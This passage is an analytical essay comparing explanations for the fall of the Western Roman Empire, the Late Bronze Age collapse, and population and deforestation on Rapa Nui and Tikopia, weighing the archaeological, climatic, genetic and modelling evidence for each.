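Much of this evidence comes from laws, tax records and complaints, and people are more likely to write about a tax when they object to it. Since the 1950s, archaeological surveys have found that the countryside was thriving in the fourth century in several regions, including Syria and much of North Africa. The historian Peter Heather uses these surveys to argue, in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005), that the economy could support the larger state. Some "deserted" land may have been poor ground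 hardly worth farming at any tax rate. If Heather is right, the empire had larger reserves in 370 than Tainter thinks.

### Invasion

Heather's own explanation is that the invaders had become far more dangerous. The Huns moved into eastern Europe and drove Gothic groups across the Danube in 376, and other peoples crossed the Rhine about thirty years later. The invaders also combined into larger groups than Rome had faced before. Each lost province reduced the taxes that paid the army, which made the next one easier to lose. In 439 the Vandals took Carthage, which had supplied the city of Rome with grain. Five years later the western emperor admitted that more taxes would devastate landowners and merchants, but then introduced a sales tax.

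Sabin Roman argues against invasion as a cause because Rome had held off attackers many times before. This argument is weaker if these attackers were stronger than earlier ones. Tainter also describes the downward spiral of lost land and lost revenue, but he thinks the empire was already exhausted before the spiral began, whereas Heather thinks a fairly healthy state met an exceptional shock.

Tainter also relies on how Rome's subjects behaved. Balkan miners joined the Visigoths in 378, some communities in Gaul welcomed invaders as liberators, and many more people did nothing. But most peasants in most empires have done nothing when armies arrived, so the passivity of Rome's subjects does not show that Roman rule had become unusually bad.

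### Plague and climate

In *The Fate of Rome* (2017), the historian Kyle Harper argues that a warm, wet and stable climate helped the empire to grow, and that the natural shocks of disease and worse weather then weakened it. He emphasises the plague that began in 165, another that began around 250, and the drought that may have pushed the Huns westwards. Bubonic plague arrived in 541, during a cold period that climate historians call the Late Antique Little Ice Age. *How the Environment Topples Empires*, a favourable review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports his estimate that the disease killed about half the population and kept returning.

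The dates make this a weak explanation for the fall of the West in particular. Bubonic plague came 65 years after the last western emperor lost his throne, and the eastern empire survived it. The two earlier plagues struck both halves of the empire long before the West fell. Harper does not claim that nature directly brought down the West. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2019) describes nature's role there as an "enabler".

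Haldon, Elton and colleagues (2018) replied to Harper's book in the three-part *Plagues, climate change, and the end of an empire*. They agree that historians should take the environment seriously, but they reject his handling of the climate data and the written sources. They think he overlooked a major controversy about the plague of 165 and told a simple story of catastrophe. For the plague of the 250s, they point out that the papyri, the everyday documents that survive in Egypt's dry soil, lack the evidence one would expect. They also think he offers little evidence for his account of the bubonic plague and leaves out people's own decisions almost entirely.

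The gap in the papyri may be weaker evidence than it looks. According to Tainter, Egypt stopped registering its census after about 250, so the documents most likely to record a sudden fall in population are missing for the period in question. The death toll is therefore unknown, and Harper's argument depends on it having been high.

### Kemp and elite extraction

Luke Kemp, who compiled the list of states behind the ageing statistics, places the cause of collapse inside society but blames rulers rather than complexity. *Goliath's Curse* (2025) uses "Goliath" for a society in which a few people dominate the rest by controlling their labour and resources. Elites take more and more while competing for a limited number of high positions, which leads to coups, rebellions and bad government. Kemp calls this "diminishing returns on extraction", according to Publishers Weekly's review. In Rome, the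 profits of conquest had gone mainly to the elite, but everyone could tolerate this while taxes were low. When conquest stopped, the elite kept enriching itself while most other people became poorer. The state was then too divided to resist an invasion or recover from a plague. The Tyee (2025) notes that this argument owes much to the historian Peter Turchin, who also links collapse to inequality and competition among elites.

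Tainter had rejected this kind of explanation in 1988 because, as Sabin Roman also argues, elites misgovern in every century. He asked why the West lasted until the fifth century AD if a corrupt elite ruined Rome and that elite was already corrupt in the first century BC. This is a good objection, but it also applies to Tainter's own theory, since he thinks returns were already well past their peak under Augustus, more than 450 years before the end. Both theories need something else, such as a shock, to explain when the West fell.

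Some of Tainter's evidence fits Kemp's account better than his own. During the third-century crisis, large landowners generally did well, while townspeople of middling wealth struggled and small farmers lost their land. Powerful men got officials to undervalue their estates, and their neighbours had to pay the difference. If complexity had become too expensive for everyone, the rich should have suffered too. But a simpler explanation for the pattern is that the powerful can shift costs onto others in any crisis, whatever caused it.

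Reviewers have doubted that inequality can explain so much. According to Peace Magazine's review (2026), Kemp exaggerates the harm inequality does, says little about the cultural achievements that give people's lives meaning, and may be wrong to apply one theory to both rapid and slow breakdowns. The Irish Times' review praises the research but finds the book overconfident in places and its remedies vague. G. John Ikenberry's review in *Foreign Affairs* (2026) lists inequality, territorial overreach, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership among the causes Kemp identifies. With so many causes, it is hard to isolate the effect of inequality.

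### How far Rome supports Tainter

Tainter says he cannot test his theory with numbers because no ancient society that collapsed kept the necessary records. Researchers can count soldiers, and perhaps officials, but nobody measured benefits of complexity such as peace, order and safe trade. Sabin Roman and Erika Palmer (2019), in *Growth and Decline*, modelled the empire's rise and fall using the size of its army and the debasement of its coins, and concluded that preventing decline would have required strong central control. Army size and debasement are reasonable stand-ins for cost and financial strain, but neither measures benefit. Without such a measure, researchers risk inferring that returns were low just because a state fell.

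The eastern empire had the same laws, the same kind of bureaucracy and Diocletian's tax system, but it lasted until 1453, nearly a thousand years longer than the West, so complexity cannot have been fatal by itself. Tainter replies that the East was richer and had an easier border to defend, so its spending brought a better return. The West had only about a third of the East's budget and more than twice the length of northern frontier. This is plausible, but it makes wealth and geography the main explanation, and someone who blames invasion for the West's fall would cite the same two facts.

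Tainter adds that the East could not have collapsed, because it faced a strong rival in Persia. In his view a society can break up into simpler pieces only where no powerful neighbour is ready to absorb it. The West had no such neighbour, and the Germanic kingdoms that replaced it were smaller and simpler. He nevertheless calls the West's collapse "inevitable, as indeed it had always been", a far stronger claim than his evidence can support. Rome shows that a society can run out of the means to defend itself while its costs are rising, and that its subjects may not mind much when this happens. It doesn't show that rising complexity was the decisive cause.

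### Life after the empire

The fall of the West did not make everyone worse off. Kemp thinks people ate better and grew taller afterwards, according to The Tyee. A 2005 study of skeletons by Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten gives him some support, finding that average heights in Europe stagnated under the empire and rose in the fifth and sixth centuries. Tainter adds that the new kingdoms cost less to run and fought off some invaders better than the late empire had. North Africa grew richer under the Vandals, then poorer again when the eastern emperor Justinian reconquered it and brought back imperial taxes.

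In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), however, Bryan Ward-Perkins argued that comfort declined sharply across much of the West, based on evidence from pottery, roof tiles, coins and the size of cattle. Under the empire, ordinary farmers had owned good factory-made pottery and often had tiled roofs. In Britain both almost disappeared in the fifth century, and he thinks the economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans came. Kemp accepts that such losses could be severe. A district that had specialised in one product and bought everything else was in serious trouble when long-distance trade ended.

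People could have become both taller and poorer in goods. War, disease and migration had reduced the population, leaving more pasture, milk and meat for each person. Lower taxes may also have helped. But the taller skeletons belong to people who survived the collapse or were born later, so we can learn little from them about how people experienced it.

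## The end of the Late Bronze Age: which societies survived the same shocks

The Roman East is the only close comparison for the Roman West, and one comparison is weak evidence. Around 1200 BC, drought, famine, war and perhaps earthquakes struck a group of neighbouring societies in the eastern Mediterranean and Near East. Some disappeared and others prospered, so this period is a better case for studying outside catastrophes and what helps societies survive them.

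### Palaces, copper and tin

The great powers of the time were Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia in Mesopotamia, and the Hittites in central Anatolia (now Turkey). Greece had the Mycenaean palaces, and rich trading towns lined the coasts of Cyprus, Syria and Canaan. In many of these places a palace collected grain, oil and wool from the countryside and used them to support soldiers, scribes and craftsmen.

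Late Bronze Age societies needed each other for metal. Bronze is about 90% copper and 10% tin, and the copper came from Cyprus and the tin from Turkey or Central Asia (Linkov, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2024, *Are civilizations destined to collapse?*). A ship that sank off Uluburun, on Turkey's southern coast, carried copper, tin, raw glass and spices from at least seven states. Trade also let cities outgrow their own farmland, because they could import grain after a bad harvest (Galaitsi, Trump and colleagues, 2025, *Navigating the precipice*).

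Much of this ended within a few decades. The Hittite Empire broke up after about five centuries as a major power, and its court left the capital, Hattusa, before the city burned. In Greece, some palaces burned and others were abandoned. Nobody built new ones, and the palaces' writing system went out of use. Attackers destroyed Ugarit, a major port on the Syrian coast, and its people never rebuilt it. The historian Bret Devereaux (*Collections*, A Collection of Unmitigated Pedantry, 2026) judges the collapse meaningfully worse than the fall of the Roman West, though less total than scholars once thought.

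### Drought and famine

For years the main evidence of drought was pollen in mud cores, which shows when trees and crops gave way to plants suited to drier land. *Environmental Roots of the Late Bronze Age Crisis* (Kaniewski, Van Campo and colleagues, 2013) uses a core from a salt lake in Cyprus to argue that a 300-year drought caused famine and drove raiders across the sea.

The radiocarbon dates are too imprecise to show whether drought caused the collapse. Knapp and Manning (2016), in *Crisis in Context*, noted that the Cypriot core had only three radiocarbon dates and was hardly dated after 1300 BC. An earlier core from Syria was the best available, and it placed the last wet spell before the drought somewhere between 1310 and 1106 BC. The drought could therefore have begun early enough to have caused the collapse, or too late. Knapp and Manning accepted that the region became drier but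 could not link this to any event more closely than within a century.

Sturt Manning then looked for a record with a date for every year. *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* (Manning, Kocik and colleagues, 2023) uses juniper timbers from Gordion, about 230 km west of Hattusa. Junipers there grow narrow rings when spring and early summer are dry. The researchers removed the effect of the trees' age, then ranked 701 years of growth. A modern weather station nearby records less than 250 mm of rain, too little for a grain harvest, in about one year in 16, so they treated the narrowest sixteenth of the rings as signs of severe drought.

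Between about 1270 and 1135 BC, two or more such years came in a row only once, in 1198, 1197 and 1196 BC, give or take three years. A second test measured carbon isotopes in four of the trees. Leaves close their pores in dry weather, which raises the share of carbon-13 in the wood. The results suggested dry conditions from about 1232 to 1192 BC, peaking around 1195.

Farmers in the region stored enough food to survive one bad year, but three in a row would have emptied the stores. Study co-author Brita Lorentzen told the Cyprus Mail (*Tree study shows how drought may have doomed ancient Hittite empire*, 2023) that the tax base would then have collapsed and much of the army would have deserted. The Hittite heartland had no port, and ox-carts could not haul enough grain across the mountains.

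This is the most precise evidence for any of the shocks, but it does not show that drought was enough to end the empire. The same tree rings record an earlier three-year drought, in 1494–1492 BC, which the Hittite kingdom survived. Severe years also cluster, with three runs of three in the 701-year record. If they came at random, at a rate of one year in 16, the chance of even one such run would be only about one in six. Some of the clustering may come from the trees, since a juniper weakened by one dry summer can grow poorly in the next. Manning and colleagues conclude that the drought contributed to the collapse but did not cause it alone.

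Letters show that people went hungry. An official in the Syrian city of Emar wrote home to Ugarit that "we will all die of hunger" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2014). But of nine texts that mention grain shortages in Hittite lands, only two date from the very end of the thirteenth century BC. The other seven are probably earlier, so the empire had already faced shortages for some time.

Evidence from crops is mixed. Karakaya and Riehl found little sign of water stress in ancient plants from Syria, according to *Bronze Age Collapse*. In 2025 a study of vines and olives from across the Levant, *Fluctuations of viti- and oleiculture traditions*, reported considerable drought stress in the Late Bronze Age, even at sites that normally have enough rain. However, the study covers more than three centuries, and the stress may partly reflect wars that disrupted farming. The newest work, by Katherine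 Power and Qiong Zhang, uses a climate model of the past 8,000 years. The worst droughts in the model came when several natural climate cycles coincided on top of a slow drying trend, according to Stockholm University's *Unravelling the climate behind the collapse of Bronze Age civilizations* (2026). This could explain why a drought was exceptional, but dated evidence is still needed to show that one occurred.

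### Raiders, burnt cities and earthquakes

The pharaoh Ramesses III had an account of the "Sea Peoples" carved on his temple at Medinet Habu, claiming that they had swept away the Hittites and other states before he defeated them in the eighth year of his reign. He had good reason to exaggerate the enemy's strength, and the Hittites' orderly departure from Hattusa does not fit his story well.

The eighth year of Ramesses III was either 1188 or 1177 BC, depending on how Egyptologists count the reigns. The earlier date puts the drought, the end of the Hittite Empire and the attack on Egypt within about ten years of each other. The later date leaves nearly twenty years between the drought and the empire's end, which weakens the link between them. The American archaeologist Eric Cline named his popular history of the collapse *1177 B.C.* (2014) after the later date. Knapp and Manning call such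 dates best guesses that rest partly on circular reasoning.

Burnt layers in excavated towns are even harder to date. At Tell Tweini, in the kingdom of Ugarit, Kaniewski's team dated the destruction to 1194–1190 BC. When Knapp and Manning reanalysed the same radiocarbon samples, the most likely range was 1182–1111 BC, later than the original estimate. A burnt layer also doesn't show who started the fire, but Galaitsi and colleagues note that only the elite quarters burned at Hazor, in Canaan, which suggests a revolt.

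Some of the destruction may never have happened. In *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies at the End of the Bronze Age*, the archaeologist Jesse Millek re-examined the claims site by site and concluded that warfare and earthquakes mattered much less than scholars had thought, and that the age ended more slowly. Cumonow (2025) reviewed 48 sites in the southern Levant and accepted a violent destruction only where there were at least three signs of violence. This rule will miss real attacks that left few traces, but it is better than the older habit of blaming every ash layer on invaders.

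Earthquakes are the weakest explanation among the proposed shocks. In 2000 Cline and the geophysicist Amos Nur suggested that a cluster of them struck the region over about fifty years. In 2018 Klaus-G. Hinzen and colleagues examined the Mycenaean citadels of Tiryns and Midea and doubted that earthquakes explained the damage there.

### How trade links could spread failure

These societies had survived wars, plagues, droughts and a huge volcanic eruption on Santorini. Those who favour a systems-collapse explanation argue that this time several troubles struck at once, and that trade and diplomacy spread the damage. Kemp and Cline (2022), in *Systemic Risk and Resilience*, describe a chain reaction in which the loss of key cities disrupted trade and cut state revenue, leading to rebellion, migration, more war and the loss of more cities.

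Linkov and colleagues, including Cline, tested the idea with a computer model of nine regions and the city of Ugarit. Strong diplomatic ties link these ten members in one network, and strong trade ties link them in another. A member fails in both networks if it has fewer than two working diplomatic partners or loses more than two-thirds of its trade links. The researchers removed members to see which others failed.

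Removing any single member brought down at most one other. Removing two at once caused no further damage for 27 of the 45 possible pairs and a little for 15. Removing any of the other three pairs brought down most or all of the rest. One of those pairs was the Hittites and Ugarit, which actually fell at about the same time. In that run, western Anatolia, Cyprus and Canaan failed first, then Greece and Crete, then Egypt, and finally Assyria and Babylonia.

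The model also shows why a spell of bad climate could be so dangerous. Suppose, as an invented example, that the Hittites and Ugarit each have an independent 5% chance of failing in a given decade. The chance that both fail is 0.25%. If drought raises each chance to 20%, the chance that both fail rises to 4%, sixteen times as high. Galaitsi and colleagues add that Tainter's diminishing returns had already weakened each society, though nobody has measured this.

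However, the model predicts too much collapse, since Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia survived. Linkov and colleagues count it partly in the model's favour that these three fell last in the simulation, but Cyprus fell in the first wave, and in reality it did better than any of them. The rules were also chosen partly by trial and error. Requiring only one diplomatic partner made the network too hard to break, while requiring three made it collapse before anything had gone wrong. More basically, members of the network can only lose links, whereas real merchants can look for new customers.

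Fitzsimmons (2026) objects in *Why the Bronze Age collapsed* that drought, famine and invaders cannot explain why the empires never came back. This is a good objection to explanations that rely on the shocks alone. The loss of the network partly answers it, since a Greek king who rebuilt his palace in 1150 BC would have found few rulers to trade with and few scribes to keep accounts. But Cline estimates in an article for the American Society of Overseas Research that the network took about four centuries to revive, which is a long time to attribute to a lack of trading partners.

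### Cline's comparison of the survivors

In *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), Cline compares how eight societies fared afterwards.

| Society | After 1200 BC | Main water supply and access to the sea |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenicia (central Canaan) | Took over much Mediterranean trade and spread the alphabet | Rain; ports |
| Cyprus | Kept trading and pioneered ironworking | Rain; ports |
| Assyria | Kept its kings and writing, and expanded in the ninth century BC | River Tigris |
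| Babylonia | Kept its kings and writing | River Euphrates |
| Egypt | Survived, but lost its lands in Canaan and declined | River Nile; ports |
| Southern Canaan | Egyptian rule ended; new kingdoms arose, including Israel and Judah | Rain; ports |
| Mycenaean Greece | Lost its palaces and writing; people lived in villages | Rain; ports |
| Hittites | Empire ended; small kingdoms carried on in the south-east | Rain; almost landlocked |

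Cline ranks the surviving societies with terms from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A society copes if it gets by with what it has, adapts if it adjusts while keeping its basic structure, and transforms if it changes that structure. He thinks Egypt merely coped, Assyria and Babylonia adapted, and the Phoenicians and Cypriots transformed. He calls the last two "antifragile", meaning that they gained from disorder (interview notes, Audioboom). The destruction of Ugarit, for instance, removed a rival port.

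Cline credits survival to contingency plans, strong defences, reliable water and a contented working class (Bower, 2024, *How societies thrived, survived or died when the Bronze Age ended*). Kemp and Cline also point to political structure. Assyria switched from trade to conquest, while the Hittites of northern Syria had a loose, semi-feudal organisation whose parts could survive separately.

### Resilience or luck

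Eight cases are very few to draw lessons from, especially if a historian can choose among many traits. If a historian examined 20 traits that had nothing to do with survival, and each society had an even chance of having each one, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one trait matched the outcome in seven or more of the eight societies.

The societies also did not face the same shocks. Egypt's harvests depended on rain that fell far to the south, in Ethiopia, so a drought in Anatolia need not have affected them. Manning and colleagues expect severe Anatolian droughts to have spared parts of the wider region. Geography alone explains the table fairly well, without considering planning or good government. A rule that societies with a great river or a port survive and others do not would be right about all five survivors and the Hittites, and wrong only about Greece and southern Canaan.

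Some of the traits that Cline links to survival may be inferred from survival itself. The main evidence that workers were content, for example, is that they did not revolt. Traits that researchers can check independently don't always favour the survivors. The Hittites had dams, reservoirs, grain silos and heavily fortified cities, which look very much like contingency plans and strong defences, but their empire still collapsed.

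Comparing neighbours is a fairer test because they faced more similar shocks. Emar and Carchemish both stood on the Euphrates under Hittite rule. Attackers destroyed Emar, while the king of Carchemish, Kuzi-Teshub, took the vacant title of Great King and founded his own kingdom (Millek 2020). Carchemish was already the seat of a Hittite viceroy, so it could govern itself when the capital failed, which supports Kemp and Cline's point about structure. It may also have escaped attack. Çadır Höyük, a small settlement about 70 km from Hattusa, survived too, though its surroundings may have been more favourable.

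To tell resilience from luck, researchers would have to measure a trait before the shock, measure the shock separately in each place, and test whether the trait predicts survival after accounting for the shock's severity. Carbon isotopes in grain, measured the same way in every region, could show how severe the drought was locally. House sizes and burials from before 1200 BC could serve as a proxy for contentment. A trait that confers resilience should also predict survival in other crises, such as the drought around 2200 BC.

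The most useful comparison may be between the Hittites of the 1490s BC, who survived three years of drought, and their descendants, who collapsed after three more in the 1190s. Archaeologists have found a vast silo from the early period at Hattusa and smaller, scattered ones from later. If the stores held much less grain per person by 1200, that would be good evidence that the Hittites had become less resilient. If they held as much or more, something else must explain the different outcomes, perhaps the dry decades before the second drought.

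## Rapa Nui and Tikopia: using up an island's resources

The Bronze Age kingdoms had neighbours, trade and enemies, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one problem. Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is a simpler case. It covers 164 km² of the Pacific, and the closest inhabited island is more than 1,900 km away. Marshall notes in *What really happened on Easter Island?* (2026) that, for decades, an influential theory held that the island's people, the Rapanui, caused their own downfall.

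Jared Diamond made the story of Rapa Nui's collapse famous in *Collapse* (2005). As the University of Arizona's *Study challenges popular idea that Easter Islanders committed 'ecocide'* retells it, Polynesian settlers multiplied beyond what the island could feed, felled all its trees, killed off the seabirds and exhausted the soil. Some estimates put their peak population at 15,000 or more. Famine, war and cannibalism supposedly followed in the 1600s, and the islanders stopped carving the giant stone statues called moai. When Dutch ships arrived in 1722, only a few thousand people were left.

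### A model of people and palms

The economists Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, modelled this story with two equations adapted from a standard predator-prey model. The predators are the island's people, with population L, and the prey is its forest and soil, with stock S.

dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − αβLS

dL/dt = L(b − d + φαβS)

The term rS(1 − S/K) is natural regrowth. A small stock grows by nearly the fraction r each decade, and growth slows to nothing as the stock approaches K, the most the island can hold. The term αβLS is the harvest, which includes crops and fish caught from wooden boats. People spend a share β of their working time on it, and α measures how much that work yields. The larger the stock, the more an hour's work brings in. Because nobody owns the forest, people have no reason to limit their harvest.

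In the population equation, b and d are the birth and death rates of people who harvest nothing. Because d is larger than b, a population that harvested nothing would die out. Each person's harvest is αβS, and φ measures how much this harvest adds to population growth by raising births or lowering deaths. This is Malthus's assumption that better-fed people have more surviving children.

| Symbol | Meaning | Published value |
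|---|---|---|
| K | Largest possible stock | 12,000 units |
| r | Fastest regrowth | 0.04 (4% a decade) |
| α | Harvest per unit of labour and stock | 0.00001 |
| β | Share of labour spent on harvesting | 0.4 |
| b − d | Population growth with no harvest | −0.1 (−10% a decade) |
| φ | Effect of the harvest on population growth | 4 |

Arizona State University lists the same values in its online library of such models. They are rates per decade, not per year, and are consistent with each other. With these values, people on an untouched island could feed themselves with about a fifth of their working time, and the population would grow by 9.2% a decade, a plausible rate for early farmers.

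The population grows only while the stock is above (d − b)/φαβ, which comes to 6,250, or 52% of its original size. At that level, regrowth can support 4,792 people indefinitely. The population overshoots that number because the 40 initial settlers increase by 9% a decade at first, while the forest can never regrow by more than 4% a decade. By the time the stock has fallen to 6,250, there are about 10,000 people, and they go on depleting it. In Brander and Taylor's simulation, the population reaches this peak about 900 years after the landing, and the stock hits its lowest point some 250 years later. By 1722 about 3,800 people remain, not far from the 3,000 or so that the Dutch visit suggested.

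Brander and Taylor attributed this overshoot to the island's slow-growing palm. It was a close relative of the Chilean wine palm, which needs 40 to 60 years to bear fruit even in ideal conditions, while the coconut and fan palms of other Polynesian islands need seven to ten. When Brander and Taylor raised the forest's growth rate, r, to 0.35 to represent these faster trees and changed nothing else, the forest replaced what people took almost as soon as they took it. The simulated population rose to 42,245 and settled at 41,927, a dip too small for archaeologists to detect. Brander and Taylor call their conversion from fruiting age to growth rate "very rough", but the exact rate matters little because the crash is already too small to detect at 0.15 or 0.2.

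The comparison assumes that the settlers of Rapa Nui were otherwise like other Polynesians, and some genetic evidence now supports this. An October 2026 study of 1,050 living Polynesians found that Native Hawaiians and the Rapanui are each other's closest relatives and probably descend from the same voyagers, according to Ancient Herald's *Hawaii and Easter Island likely settled by same Polynesians* (2026).

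In the model, faster-growing trees support more people but do not make them richer. The stock ends at 6,250 in both simulations, and each person eats the same amount, because the population grows until births match deaths. If better tools double α, so that an hour's work brings in twice as much from the same stock, the final stock halves and the lasting population falls from 4,792 to about 3,700, with no more food per person.

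A renewable resource can therefore run out if people take it faster than it regrows. Brander and Taylor mention the moa, huge flightless birds that hunters on New Zealand's South Island wiped out, perhaps within about 200 years for the larger species. They also cite Newfoundland cod, whose fishery closed in 1992 when stocks were below 5% of their 1960 level.

### Did the population crash?

Brander and Taylor started their simulation in about AD 400, the settlement date that archaeologists then favoured. Most recent estimates fall between 1200 and 1280. If settlement is moved to 1200 and the published values are kept, the model produces about 3,600 people in 1722, which is close to the true number. But the model's population is still growing at that point and 88% of the forest and soil remains, whereas the real island had lost nearly all its palms. To fit the new dates, the forest would have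 to shrink far faster, and in the model the population would then shrink too.

Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, looked for genetic evidence of such a fall in population. They sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains had gone to a Paris museum in the 1870s and 1930s, and who were probably all born before the 1860s. When a population shrinks to a small remnant, many generations of descendants share few ancestors, and this affects which genetic variants they inherit together. From these patterns, the researchers estimated that the population was smallest around the founding of the colony, about 800 years before these people were born, and then grew steadily.

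More than one history could produce that curve, so the researchers also simulated populations with and without a second fall in the 1600s. Simulations in which the population fell by at least half fitted the real genomes badly, and the best fit had no fall at all. This is strong evidence against the familiar account, in which the population fell by 80–90%, but weaker evidence against a modest decline of, say, a quarter.

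Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, measured the area of the rock gardens where the Rapanui grew sweet potatoes. Broken stone in these gardens held moisture in the soil and added nutrients. An earlier satellite survey had put their area at 4.9 to 21.1 km², and other researchers had used that estimate to argue that the island might have fed over 16,000 people. Davis and colleagues trained software on gardens they had identified on the ground, then applied it to shortwave infrared images, which distinguish damp soil and different minerals better. They found only 0.76 km² of gardens, and the earlier survey had counted roads and lava flows as gardens.

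They calculated that the gardens could feed between about 700 and 3,900 people, depending on soil nitrogen and on how often farmers rested the land. The average was about 2,000, and they added half again for seafood and other crops, giving 3,000. The match with the European visitors' estimates is less impressive than it looks, because the same method gives anything from 1,100 to 5,900. Farming and building have disturbed about 17 km² in and around the main town. If a twentieth of that had once been rock garden, the total garden area would more than double. Davis and colleagues accept that some gardens have gone but think few of them were in that area. According to Science News' *A new study challenges the idea that Rapa Nui islanders caused an 'ecocide'*, other specialists think the data are too limited to support a population estimate.

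A more basic difficulty is that the islanders turned to rock gardens after burning forest to make fields had stopped working well, so the gardens are poor evidence of how many people lived off freshly burned land earlier. The genomes cover that period, which makes them better evidence that there was no crash.

### Where the forest went

Rapa Nui's forest disappeared, and nobody disputes that people helped to destroy it. Farmers burned the palms to fertilise the ground and moved on when the nutrients ran out. Trees grow back on such plots elsewhere in the Pacific, but they did not on Rapa Nui, and the archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo put much of the blame on rats.

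The settlers brought Polynesian rats, which eat palm nuts. In *Reassessing the role of Polynesian rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* (2025), Hunt and Lipo calculate that the rats could have reached 11.2 million within 47 years, and that the palms could not have regenerated if rats ate 95% of the seeds. That is nearly 700 rats per hectare, so the figure is better treated as a possibility under the model than as an estimate of the actual population. Critics, including Andreas Mieth and Hans-Rudolf Bork, think the rats mattered very little compared with people. If Hunt and Lipo are right, the rats made the palms a non-renewable resource in practice, because dead trees were not replaced.

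In Brander and Taylor's model, the whole population eventually dies out if the forest cannot regrow. The islanders survived because clearing trees gave them farmland. The model misses this because it treats forest and soil as a single resource. In Binghamton University's *Rats played major role in Easter Island's deforestation, study reveals*, Lipo says that the loss of the palms "wasn't a disaster for the people" and that palms, which are not hardwoods, could not have supplied timber for canoes. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues, by contrast, think that a lack of wood for canoes ended long-distance voyaging and left the island isolated. The islanders' genomes they studied show earlier contact with the Americas. About a tenth of the islanders' ancestry was Native American, from mixing between about 1250 and 1430.

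Hunt and Lipo have argued against the collapse story for years, and both worked on the garden survey, so these studies are not independent of each other. The genome study came from a different team.

Brander and Taylor suggested that the islanders may not have noticed the forest shrinking, because in their simulation it lost at most 5% in a typical lifetime. The shorter chronology makes this less likely. Around one of the island's wetlands, the palms disappeared between about 1520 and 1620, fast enough for someone to see much of it happen. Anyone who wanted to eat the fruit would still have had little reason to plant new palms, which took about 70 years to start fruiting, according to Binghamton University.

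### Drought and the slave raids

The end of statue building may have had more to do with drought than with the loss of trees. In *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction*, Stein, Curtin and colleagues (2025) measured hydrogen isotopes in leaf wax from the mud of two crater wetlands. Most of the island's rain falls in a few large storms, and storm rain contains less of the heavy isotope, deuterium. The wax became richer in deuterium around 1550 at both sites, and Stein and colleagues estimate that yearly rainfall dropped by 600–800 mm and stayed low into the eighteenth century. The island now gets about 1,100 mm a year, and a recent drop of about 370 mm dried out one of its crater lakes.

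The date of the drought is more certain than how much rainfall declined, because in modern records rainfall explains only about a quarter of the yearly variation in the isotopes. The timing fits the decline in building statue platforms, which began around 1550. The islanders also moved their main ritual centre to a crater with a more reliable lake and began to choose chiefs by an athletic contest. Stein and colleagues interpret these changes as a society reorganising itself under drought, and think neither a war nor a crash is needed to explain them.

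The population did collapse later, from causes outside the island. About 3,000 people lived there in 1862, when slave raiders from Peru began to arrive. The raiders carried off a third of the population. Many of the captives died of smallpox, and the few who returned brought the disease home. By 1877 the population had fallen by 96%, to 111.

### Tikopia

Diamond contrasted Rapa Nui with Tikopia, a volcanic island of about 5 km² in the south-eastern Solomon Islands. The archaeologists Patrick Kirch and Douglas Yen, who excavated there in the 1970s, found that people had lived on it since about 900 BC. Much like the settlers of Rapa Nui, the early Tikopians burned forest for gardens and greatly reduced the wild birds and shellfish.

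Over the following centuries their descendants replaced the burned plots with tree gardens. Breadfruit, coconut and nut trees grew above bananas, with taro and yams on the ground, so nearly every plant was useful and the soil was rarely bare. Islanders fermented breadfruit paste in pits, where it kept for years as a food reserve in case of cyclones. According to their own traditions, they got rid of their pigs around 1600 because the animals rooted up gardens and ate food that people could have eaten. Diamond estimates that producing a pound of pork took about ten pounds of vegetables. Getting rid of the pigs meant that chiefs gave up a luxury they valued.

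The anthropologist Raymond Firth, who lived on Tikopia in 1928 and 1929, counted nearly 1,300 people and described how they kept their numbers down. The chiefs' yearly ritual message included a warning against large families. Couples practised withdrawal, and many younger sons never married. Women had abortions, and parents killed some newborns. Young men sometimes set out on sea voyages they were unlikely to survive. The islanders also remembered times when one group had driven another off the island.

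In Brander and Taylor's model, a birth rate lower by two percentage points a decade, so that b − d is −0.12, reduces the lasting population from 4,792 to 3,750 but gives each person a fifth more food. An equal rise in the death rate has the same effect, because only the gap between births and deaths matters. The model therefore gives the same result whether a society uses contraception or kills infants. On Tikopia, the burden of limiting the population fell mostly on newborns, on women who risked dangerous abortions and on young men without land.

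It is unclear how much of Tikopia's success came from its people's choices. The island is warm and wet, and its coconuts bear fruit within a decade, so Brander and Taylor's model would predict no visible crash there even if the islanders had not killed their pigs or limited births. Tikopia supported over 250 people per km² in 1929, while Rapa Nui had about 18 in 1722. If there was no crash on Rapa Nui, the two islands are more alike than Diamond thought. People continued to live on both for centuries after badly damaging the original environment.

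### From two islands to a planet

Economists have often treated Rapa Nui as a small model of the Earth, as Dalton, Coats and Taylor observe in *Economics and the Easter Island Metaphor*. The comparison is attractive because neither has anywhere else to turn when a resource fails. But the islanders had no fossil fuels and lived on sunlight, through plants and fish, and on their own muscles. They damaged that flow of energy when they lost the forest, but they could not use it up. Industrial societies run mainly on coal, oil and gas, which can be used up, and the World3 computer model of the 1970s was an attempt to trace the consequences for the whole world. Fossil energy also gives industrial societies fertiliser, pumps and long-distance transport, which the islanders could not fall back on.

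The population equation also fits modern countries badly. Brander and Taylor point out that in rich societies higher incomes go with slower population growth, the opposite of the relationship φ represents. A modern overshoot would have to come mainly from rising consumption per person.

The two islands are also not a fair sample, because writers chose Rapa Nui when they thought it had failed and Tikopia because it had lasted. Polynesians also settled twelve "mystery islands" that were empty when Europeans found them, so researchers cannot ask descendants about those communities' rules on births. Brander and Taylor's model gives a possible reason for these failures. With the published values, an island cannot support a permanent population if K, the carrying capacity of its resources, is below 6,250, and all but one of the twelve have relatively small capacities. Tikopia shows that a small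 society can last three thousand years on a few square kilometres, but it does not show how often this happens.

Tikopia was also partly open to the outside world. Missionaries discouraged the old limits on births, and the population reached about 1,750 by 1952. Two cyclones in the next fourteen months wrecked the gardens, and the colonial government shipped in food.

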